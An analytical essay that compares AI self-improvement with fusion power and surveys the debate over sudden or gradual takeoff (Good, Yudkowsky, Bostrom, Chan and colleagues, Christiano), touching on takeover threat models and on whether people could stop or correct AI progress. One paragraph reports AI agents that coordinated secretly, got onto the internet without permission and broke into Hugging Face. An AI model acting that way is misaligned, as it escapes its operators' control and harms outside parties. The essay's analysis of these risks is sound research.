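# Self-improving AI compared with ordinary technologies such as fusion power, and the debate over sudden or gradual progress

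## How ordinary technologies improve, and what self-improvement would change

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The term includes partial loops, in which people still do much of the work. Many writers on AI think such a loop would set AI apart from every earlier technology, because none of those could take over the job of designing its successor. Some of them expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Others expect progress to become very fast without a sudden jump, and a third group thinks AI will improve and spread much as electricity and computers did. The disagreement is mostly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the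 best people at nearly all intellectual work.

It is easier to see what a self-improvement loop would add after looking at a technology without one, such as fusion power. Physicists have worked on fusion since the 1950s. It is difficult and expensive and could matter a great deal, but a better fusion reactor does not design the next one.

### What a fusion reactor has to do

A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), and captures the energy released. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be around 100 million degrees or hotter. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it must stay clear of the reactor walls. Most large machines are tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. The main alternative is to crush a tiny fuel capsule with lasers so quickly that the fuel burns before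 it flies apart.

A plasma's density, temperature and confinement time (how long it keeps its heat) determine whether it gives back more energy than it took to heat. The Lawson criterion, which Wurzel and Hsu (2021) explain in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, relates these quantities to the energy gain Q, which is fusion energy out divided by heating energy in. Multiplying the three quantities gives the triple product, which physicists can follow over time. It is a crude measure because, as Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extra density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a plasma that is too cool. For example, the MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product above 10²¹, but at a temperature far too low for that to mean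 breakeven.

Still, the measure allows a comparison across decades, and the tokamak results that Wurzel and Hsu collected make a striking series. (They give temperature in kiloelectronvolts, or keV, each about 11.6 million degrees.)

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Multiple of the 1969 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| TFR | 1974 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 65 |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,200 |
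| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6,000 |
| JET | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | about 30,000 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | about 40,000 |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 370,000 |

From 1969 to 1984 the triple product doubled roughly every fourteen months, faster than chip makers have usually doubled the number of transistors on a chip. From 1984 to 1995 a doubling took about four years. The 1995 result was still the tokamak record when Wurzel and Hsu updated their tables in 2025. So a technology with no self-improvement in it at all can move very fast for fifteen years, and then hardly move for thirty. (Part of the flat stretch is a matter of aims: JET's operators ran their 2021 and 2023 campaigns to test long pulses for ITER, with no thought of a record.)

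Energy gain, or Q, is the more familiar measure, and it depends heavily on what is counted as energy input. No tokamak has reached a Q of 1; JET came closest, with about 0.67 in 1997. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, passed 1 in December 2022 and reached 4.13 in April 2025. NIF's figures count only the laser light that reaches the target as input. In a seminar, Kritcher (2023), speaking for the team behind the 2022 shot, put the fusion yield at just over 3.1 megajoules, the laser energy at 2.05 megajoules and the electricity drawn from the wall at 300 to 400 megajoules. The fusion yield was therefore about 1% of the electricity used.

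### Where the projects stand, and what holds them up

After the 1990s, the next advance in fusion required a different kind of machine. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked in fusion before turning to AI policy, explains in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025) that a tokamak fit for a power plant must either be much larger than existing ones or have much stronger magnets.

ITER, which 35 nations are building in southern France, takes the first route. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of plasma heating, a Q of 10, for at least 400 seconds, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). It will not generate electricity. Construction began in 2010, with first plasma due in 2018, but that date was pushed back to 2025 and then delayed again. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata*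 (2026) gives 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, 44 years after TFTR set its record. On 25 and 26 November 2026, a crew of more than 100 lowered the seventh of nine reactor modules into the pit, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) estimates the project's total cost at about €22 billion.

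Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of an MIT group, takes the second route with a compact tokamak named SPARC. In July 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete (Power Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). In August, Shankland's article for the company, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), promised a start "in coming months" and said the design aims for a Q above 10. In February a CFS executive had named 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *The 'Power Move'*, 2026). These are the company's own forecasts, and the industry has a long record of missed dates. Other firms are further behind. Pacific Fusion broke ground on its New Mexico research campus only in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile.

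The pace of progress in fusion depends partly on money and materials. CFS alone has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital ever raised by fusion companies, and Heninger thinks the field would have moved faster with more government funding. SPARC became possible because, around 2018, researchers learned to make a superconducting tape strong enough to build with. Heninger says the tape doubles the magnetic field, which cuts the volume and cost of a reactor by a factor of eight. CFS then needed several more years to turn the tape into magnets, with one large prototype in 2021 and another in 2024.

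Construction also takes a long time. Making the steel sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel took sixteen years, and Europe's five sectors alone took more than two million hours of work. Many steps have to happen in order. The head of the assembly programme explained in 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* that the module installed last November lay on the critical path, so any delay to it would have delayed everything after it.

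People get better at building fusion machines with practice. ITER's crews needed 18 months to assemble their first module and 6 months and 10 days for a later one, ITER announced. The seventh took about 5.3 months, the shortest time so far, according to IT之家's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*. Scientists can also get better results without a new machine. NIF's scientists found in computer simulations that the sharp-edged layer of tungsten in their fuel capsules was probably stirring capsule material into the fuel. They smoothed the edges and got up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as in the closest comparable shot, as *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reports. Feedback in ordinary technologies therefore runs through people, who learn from one machine and use the lesson on the next.

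The product itself adds very little to this. A fusion reactor produces energy, which fusion research has never lacked. The 400 megajoules that NIF drew for its 2022 shot come to about 111 kilowatt-hours, perhaps twenty dollars' worth at household prices. A first working power station would teach its builders a great deal and surely bring in investors, but its electricity would barely help them design the second one.

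### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a technology for which this would no longer hold. The argument is short:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
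4. Those machines could design better ones still. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people ever need to make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the argument often omit this condition, as Gizmodo pointed out. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back before 1965, to a 1959 text by Good and, in a looser form, to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

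Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition. The argument depends on step 4, which doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better again, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21%. An explosion requires the gains to hold up or each round to take less time. Whether either happens depends on how hard AI research becomes as it advances, not on the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Good also started late in the process, with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything. A weaker system can do part of the research, so the loop may run for years, slowly at first, before any such machine exists.

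The argument does establish that the two products differ in kind. AI research needs skilled people, money, time and compute, which is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. It produces a system that can write code, propose experiments and read the results, which is a large part of what those skilled people do. So AI research produces one of its own inputs. The supply of this skilled work can also grow quickly. A new plasma physicist needs about ten years of university training, while a company with a trained AI system can run as many copies as its computers have room for.

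Engineers have long used tools to make better tools, such as computers to design chips and compilers to build better compilers, although people still did the inventing. The self-improvement loop directly increases only some of the inputs to AI progress. Being brilliant at research does not give an AI system more chips, and a three-month training run still takes three months until someone finds a faster way. The generation time is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the next one it helped build. If hardware and experiments determine the generation time, AI progress could look much more like ITER's than Good imagined.

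### Why one industry races and the other cooperates

Heninger compared fusion and AI for another purpose, to ask whether a race between AI companies is inevitable. In early 2025, the two industries looked similar to someone who had worked in one and was watching the other. Each had roughly ten major players, including both companies and governments. In each, building something impressive took about a billion dollars, and success was expected to have large effects on the world economy. But AI companies talked openly about beating their rivals, while most fusion companies did not.

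Heninger attributes this to culture. In 1969 the Soviet scientists behind the T-3 tokamak invited British colleagues to Moscow to measure its temperature for themselves, and fusion researchers kept working together across the Iron Curtain for the rest of the Cold War. The newer companies that came out of universities and national laboratories have continued to cooperate. CFS supplies its superconducting tape, the most important new material in the field, to firms trying to build competing reactors. Helion is more comfortable with talk of leading a race, but other companies have not followed its example. Heninger concludes that companies race when their people collectively believe they are in a race, and that similar incentives can exist alongside either a racing or a cooperative culture.

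Several readers on LessWrong, the discussion site where the essay appeared, objected that the incentives in AI and fusion are not similar. One, mishka, noted that people expect strong AI systems to play a growing part in making later AI systems, whereas the energy for designing or building fusion plants can come from any source. Another, bhishma, argued that if a leading AI developer can use its lead to pull further ahead, it matters enormously who arrives first. A third, AnthonyC, noted that fusion plants are manufactured goods, so their cost should fall by a steady percentage each time the number built doubles. (At 20% per doubling, for example, the thousandth plant would cost about a tenth as much as the first.) That takes decades, because people must design and permit every plant, and a company that opens one five years before its rivals has not won the market.

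Heninger granted that the difference might be real but did not find it obvious, since nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Even if one does, Heninger added, the race would look very different if the leaders credibly committed to helping the others through it. AnthonyC doubted that the leaders could make such a commitment credible, since they don't reliably follow their own published policies.

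The commenters seem to have the stronger argument, though neither side quite spelled out why. An AI company that expects the leader to pull away for good has a reason to hurry that no fusion company has, even if the self-improvement loop isn't real. Heninger comes close to this point in a footnote that compares what the two industries believe they would win (a rescued climate, against rule over much of the observable universe) and calls both futures stories that people have made up. But such stories create incentives when people invest because of them. Heninger's broader point holds, because beliefs and norms can change in a way that plasma physics can't. Heninger also makes a testable prediction that after SPARC passes a Q of 5, CFS will still be supplying tape, or planning to, to at least three other fusion start-ups. SPARC has not yet reached that Q.

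### Sudden, fast and uncontrollable

Arguments about self-improving AI often conflate three claims: that progress would be sudden, that it would be fast, and that nobody could control it. Any one of them can be true without the others.

Progress is sudden when it includes a discontinuity, a single advance that puts a measure of progress far above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is how many years of progress at the past rate it delivers at once. Progress without a discontinuity is gradual, even if it is fast. For example, fusion's triple product rose six-thousandfold between 1969 and 1984 through a succession of machines, each building on the ones before.

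Two hypothetical curves show the difference. Both start with a measure of AI ability that has been doubling every year. On the first curve, the doublings get faster, taking 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. On the second, the measure follows the old trend for a year, then a single discovery multiplies it by eight (three years of progress at the old rate), and after that it doubles only every three years.

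| Month | Smooth and fast | Jump, then slow | Old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2, then 16 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 8 | 19 | 3.4 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 19.6 | 3.7 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 19.9 | 3.8 |
| 48 | (off the scale) | 32 | 16 |

The first curve has no jump, and it reaches 32 in under two years. Mathematically it becomes infinite at month 24, so something would have to flatten it before then. The second curve has an enormous jump but takes four years to reach 32, only one year less than the old trend would have. Someone who asks only whether AI progress will be "continuous" would worry about the second curve and feel reassured by the first.

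Control is also a separate question. It depends on the stages between today's AI and superintelligence at which people might learn, correct course or stop. The jump skips some of these stages but then leaves years to study the result. The smooth curve passes through all of them, but its last two doublings together take about ten weeks, less time than most governments need to draft a rule. A slow pace does not guarantee control either. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen smoothly for well over a century, and three decades of climate treaties have not stopped the rise.

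Fusion builders have had an easier time stopping to fix mistakes. In July 2023, ITER's engineers removed an installed module after finding cracks in its cooling pipes and misshapen surfaces where it was to be welded. Disassembling it took about half a year, according to Chip.pl. The unfinished reactor did not become more powerful in the meantime, and no rival was about to win the energy market for good. An AI company that stopped for six months to take a system apart would have to consider what its competitors would do with their own systems in that time.

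## The case that self-improvement makes AI a different kind of technology

The best-known case for treating AI as a different kind of technology comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Yudkowsky argued it out with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their shorthand for an AI making itself vastly more capable in a very short time.)

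### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

Yudkowsky started his argument with natural selection. Over billions of years it has produced cats and butterflies, while the process itself (mutate, recombine, reproduce) has stayed simple and hardly changed. Genes do not normally improve natural selection. The rare exceptions, such as the first cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, mattered so much that biologists divide the history of life by them.

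Brains had little effect on the world at first, because whatever an animal learned died with it. Human brains had more effect because people can pass on what they learn and design things far faster than evolution does. A programmer can put together a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, while a single mutation that gives a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Culture and science then built up quickly, with each discovery making others possible. But people made this progress with what Yudkowsky later called "essentially constant human brain architectures". Writing and the scientific method help people think, so a little of this progress has improved the people making it, but nobody has yet used science to build themselves a much better brain.

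An AI that could redesign itself would have no such fixed part except the laws of physics. Yudkowsky therefore thought it was a mistake to extend a curve of past growth into the age of such machines. The more useful graph plots improvement against the effort put into it. Until now, improvements have barely changed the source of that effort. Once they supply the effort themselves, progress over time would look completely different, even if the underlying problems are no easier or harder. An AI strong enough to improve itself would do so faster and faster, while one that was too weak would make no progress. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later summary of one of the posts, gives the prediction as "either see it flatline, or FOOM", and calls progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely.

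In one reply, Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better ones and never came close to dominating anything. Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is how quickly a project's output becomes its input. Engelbart's tools made people somewhat more productive, but people still had to invent each new tool.

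Yudkowsky admitted that the argument from history was an analogy that could support qualitative predictions at best. The argument also involves an AI rewriting its own code as a programmer might. Today's systems are large neural networks that nobody knows how to edit in that way, so improving them mostly means running experiments and training a successor. The self-improvement loop still exists, but each round takes much longer than rewriting code.

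### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky imagined a friend who hears about compound interest, buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 and spends the $500 it pays each year, so never gets richer. Someone who reinvested the $500 at the same 5% would have about $115,000 after fifty years. Human civilisation reinvests in schools, laboratories and better tools, and the result has been steady growth of a few percent a year. For growth to become explosive, the rate of return also has to rise, or the interest has to arrive sooner and sooner.

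Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the quantity that matters the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more or better thinking to use in the next round. The returns are how much it gains each round. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, stated the optimistic view of these returns as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If this thesis is true, the doubtful step in Good's argument, from one better machine to ever better ones, also holds.

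Yudkowsky illustrated the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to *k* more neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

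The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been under 1. In a reactor that reached 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone (those released immediately), the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster, with the same return per round. For AI, the equivalent delay is the time between one generation and the next. A company can put better software to use within days, but a better chip may need a new factory.

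Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes along these lines:

- With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain takes so much more effort that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and AI systems wouldn't be worth the cost of building.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, perhaps until it doubles every year or even every month. People have some chance to react. (Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view.)
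- With *k* well above 1 and quick reinvestment, a single AI pulls away from everyone else, mostly by improving its software and getting hold of computers that already exist.

Yudkowsky expected the last of these. The evidence is mixed, and he listed much that does not support the case. In chess, for instance, exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program only steady gains in its rating. Better software has raised ratings more. IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations per second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that.

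Intel has spent exponentially more money and researchers' time on each generation of chips, but the chips' power has doubled faster than the spending. Returns look weaker in science as a whole. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He relied most on evidence from human evolution, which didn't seem to need more and more time for each further gain in intelligence.

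Yudkowsky argued that these cases are all true at once and describe different parts of one complicated relationship, so people should look for a causal model that fits all of them rather than pick the one that looks most like AI and stop there. He complained that debates of this sort tend to end with someone saying, in effect, "I'm taking my reference class and going home." His advice is good, but the 2013 report did not supply the model and posed the size of the returns as an open problem.

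Yudkowsky acknowledged that much else was unknown. Nobody understood minds as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so nobody could calculate the point at which self-improvement would start to sustain itself. Yudkowsky thought an AI could reach that point well before it was as capable as Good's machine, but called the minimum conditions a great open uncertainty. Getting from there to superintelligence might take years or seconds, and Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could work out when that process would begin. Yudkowsky's confidence in a very rapid takeoff therefore seems to come from a reading of human evolution and a belief that human thinking is far from the best possible. That belief is plausible, since people play chess with visual systems that evolved for spotting tigers, but improvements could still be hard to find.

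### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same problem as a fraction. According to Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or

dI/dt = O / R

Optimisation power (O) is the skilled effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The effort comes from the project building the system, the rest of the world, and the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more of this effort than everyone else combined.

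In Bostrom's main example, the builders put in a constant effort and the system's ability doubles every 18 months, a rate he chose to roughly match past progress in hardware and software. Steady doublings from constant effort mean that recalcitrance halves each time ability doubles. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as its builders, so the total effort is twice what it was. The system's contribution then keeps growing with its ability. If *c* is the builders' constant effort and *I* is the system's ability, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the one after it takes under five. The system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months of the crossover. At 18 months the equation gives infinity, though physical limits would intervene before then.

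It is worth working out what happens if everything else in this example stays the same and only recalcitrance behaves differently after the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Twice as capable | 8 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves with each doubling of ability (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 39 months | 13 years |
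| Doubles with each doubling of ability | 15 months | 12 years | about 2,100 years |

The system passes the crossover in every row, and by the time it is eight times as capable, it is doing eight-ninths of the work. Yet progress does not explode in the bottom row, where an eightfold gain takes twelve years, whereas the builders alone had been achieving one every four and a half years. So the crossover can't be what makes progress explode.

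Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, proved the general version of the result in the table's bottom row. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear, however much of the work the system does for itself. Benthall also complained that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. That is a little unfair, because Bostrom says nobody knows the shape of the curve around human level and that a slow takeoff, over decades or longer, remains possible. But his two worked examples cover only constant and falling recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, breaks the argument into ten steps, one of which is that recalcitrance "will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence". The bottom row of the table shows the result without that step.

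Benthall then argued that self-improvement would soon reach its limits. An AI can predict the world better by calculating more accurately or quickly, starting from better assumptions, or gathering better data. But any given hardware limits accuracy and speed, an AI can't choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and the data have to come from outside. This is a sound reason to doubt that an isolated AI with fixed hardware could improve forever. However, the argument doesn't establish how high the limits are, and AI companies don't isolate their systems or restrict them to a fixed supply of chips and data.

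Bostrom expected low recalcitrance for several reasons. A project that reached human level on modest hardware could buy a thousand times more of it. An AI that could read at human level might quickly absorb the whole internet. Finding one last missing idea might make everything else work. A commenter on the reading-group guide objected that developers would surely have used up the first two advantages on the way to human level, and this is more or less what happened. Today's systems learned from internet text long before they could do research, and the leading ones already run on very expensive hardware, a possibility Bostrom had allowed for. The rest of the case depends on how quickly research gets harder.

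An intelligence explosion could also change how much a lead matters. Bostrom looked at six Cold War technology races and found that the second country trailed the first by anywhere from one month, for putting a person into space, to 60 months, for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. If an AI project took nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, a rival six months behind would still be three months from the crossover when the leader reached superintelligence.

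### Researchers that a company can copy

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) presents a more recent and more cautious version of the case. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek, and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Some of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have both inside knowledge of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

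Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this larger workforce produces better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

The first part of the loop depends on AI systems that do research differing from human researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, lists the usual differences, which are that AI systems need no sleep, a company can run many copies at once, and what one copy learns could pass to the rest. The article adds that training a system takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so the computing power used for training could run many copies. That ratio is hard to interpret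 without knowing how long each copy runs.

A better calculation, by Chan and colleagues, starts from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers will need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also uses OpenAI's whole capacity, some of which has to serve customers, though a hundredth of that capacity would still be equivalent to 200,000 researchers.

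AI researchers could also think faster than human ones. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and Yudkowsky estimated that physics would allow thought at least a million times as fast, so a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computer power continued at the same pace after machines had overtaken human brains. Kurzweil suggested that making chips might get harder just as quickly as the machines got smarter, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should. If human engineers double computer speed every 18 months, then AI engineers running on those computers should take 18 months for the next doubling, 9 for the one after, then 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe these figures, and expected better algorithms to matter more than raw speed. The calculation also leaves out the time that experiments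 and factories take.

Coordination may be the least discussed advantage of AI. Large groups of people waste much of their combined ability. Yudkowsky's example is the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "The World". Bostrom thought an AI project could avoid some of this waste, because its parts need not have aims of their own and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach.

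An incident in 2026 only partly supports this. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on security tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So large numbers of copies can organise themselves quickly, but not necessarily to do what the company running them wants.

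However, more copies do not mean proportionally more progress. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers often duplicate each other's work, and that some valuable research is hard to divide up. They add that any number of mediocre researchers might fail to replace one genius.

### Why earlier feedback loops stayed small

Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, as when better chips help engineers design better chips. But they think AI software may differ because the technology may do more of the work itself. In earlier loops, people did most of the work, so a better tool sped up only a small part of it.

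*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a technology that only slightly speeds up its own improvement. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They would save 0.05% of their time, and their next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a difference to notice.

The effect grows with the share of the work that the technology does. If AI does a tenth of a research project and becomes twice as fast, the project takes 5% less time. If AI does nine-tenths, it takes 45% less, and if AI does everything, the time halves. These figures assume that the tasks are done one after another and that people's share takes as long as before. So as AI takes over more of the research, the same improvement in AI does more to speed up the next one. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even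 today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

This version of the argument allows for a long middle period in which people and AI systems share the work, which Yudkowsky's choice between flatlining and exploding does not describe well. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, yet Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They say the productivity gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would need. A defender of the 2008 prediction can correctly reply that no AI system yet carries out the whole process of improving itself, but this also means the prediction is of little help in judging the years before one does.

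### The assumption about returns

Suppose, then, that AI does all of the research and that companies can run millions of copies. Progress could still slow down. Whether it does depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which Chan and colleagues express with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort going into it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Under full automation, effort grows in proportion to software quality, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up when λ is larger than β, holds steady when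 they are equal, and slows when λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or *r*, and progress speeds up when it is above 1.

The argument gets from "AI helps build AI" to "progress explodes" by assuming that *r* is above 1. Bostrom's three ingredients fit the same equation. If progress is proportional to effort, the bottom row of the earlier table corresponds to an *r* of 0.5 and the middle row to an *r* of 1, once the builders' own contribution is negligible. Bostrom's example corresponds to a β of zero, so ideas never get harder to find and *r* is infinite.

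That is a very favourable assumption. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The hundredfold growth in American researchers also counts against Yudkowsky's account of history, because research effort rose greatly while human brains may have stayed the same, yet progress did not explode. Harder problems seem to have absorbed much of the extra effort.

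Any *r* above 1 will make progress accelerate, so an explosion does not require conditions as favourable as those in Bostrom's example. In a field that advances steadily, *r* is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Yudkowsky's observation that chips improved faster than Intel's spending grew therefore amounts to a claim that *r* was above 1 for chips. But Intel's money paid for factories and equipment as well as engineers, while a software loop supplies only the equivalent of more engineers, which lowers *r*. For AI software, the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1, but the error bars include values below 1.

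Another assumption is that better AI systems can be treated as more researchers, which Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable. If a more capable system finds ideas that no number of weaker ones would, the true *r* could be higher than estimated.

AI software will eventually run into physical and computational limits, so *r* would not stay above 1 forever either. Nobody knows how far off those limits are, which matters as much as whether an explosion can start. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a system of given ability about every four and a half months. If *r* fell below 1 after three more halvings, the explosion would have produced roughly the same gain as a little over a year of progress at the present rate. If *r* stayed above 1 for twenty halvings, the same training would need about a millionth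 of the computing power.

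## The case for very fast progress without a jump

Returns to research effort above 1 make AI progress accelerate without making it jump. Each AI system could do a little more of the research than the last, until people contribute almost nothing, with no single breakthrough along the way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case that takeoff will happen this way, and later debated it at length with Yudkowsky.

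### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, someone will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. That earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the later one could. Likewise, before any AI is great at improving itself, others will be mediocre at it and will already have sped up the research.

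Christiano also expects investors to see advanced AI coming and to spend heavily on it. If a company could raise a large sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would only transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. With many well-funded groups competing, there are few big improvements left for one group to find alone.

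Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to progress without a jump, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but never developed advanced technology. Christiano answers that natural selection was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, and that features nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI companies do select for usefulness. If general intelligence is very useful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get some of it early, so the first general systems will be weak.

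Christiano calls this a slow takeoff and gives a test for it. World output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, while at 3% a year the world economy needs more than two decades to double. Christiano describes a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. AI Impacts, a research group, has used the same test to ask whether anything faster would be unprecedented in economic history. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

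### How AI overtakes people without a jump

A toy model shows how AI could take over the research while progress stays smooth. Let *a* be the total progress so far, in units of what people alone achieve in a year. People add *h* each year, and AI adds *ra*, an amount proportional to how good it already is:

da/dt = h + ra

Here *r* is a yearly rate, not the returns to research effort. If *a* starts at 0, *h* = 1 and *r* = 0.5 per year, then *a* = 2(e^(0.5*t*) − 1) after *t* years.

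| Years | Total progress (*a*) | People alone | AI's yearly contribution (people's is always 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 22 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 295 | 10 | 147 |

After about 17 months, AI begins to do more of the research than people, and research is going twice as fast as people could manage alone. After ten years, AI is doing more than 99% of the work. Progress doesn't jump at any point, including when AI overtakes people.

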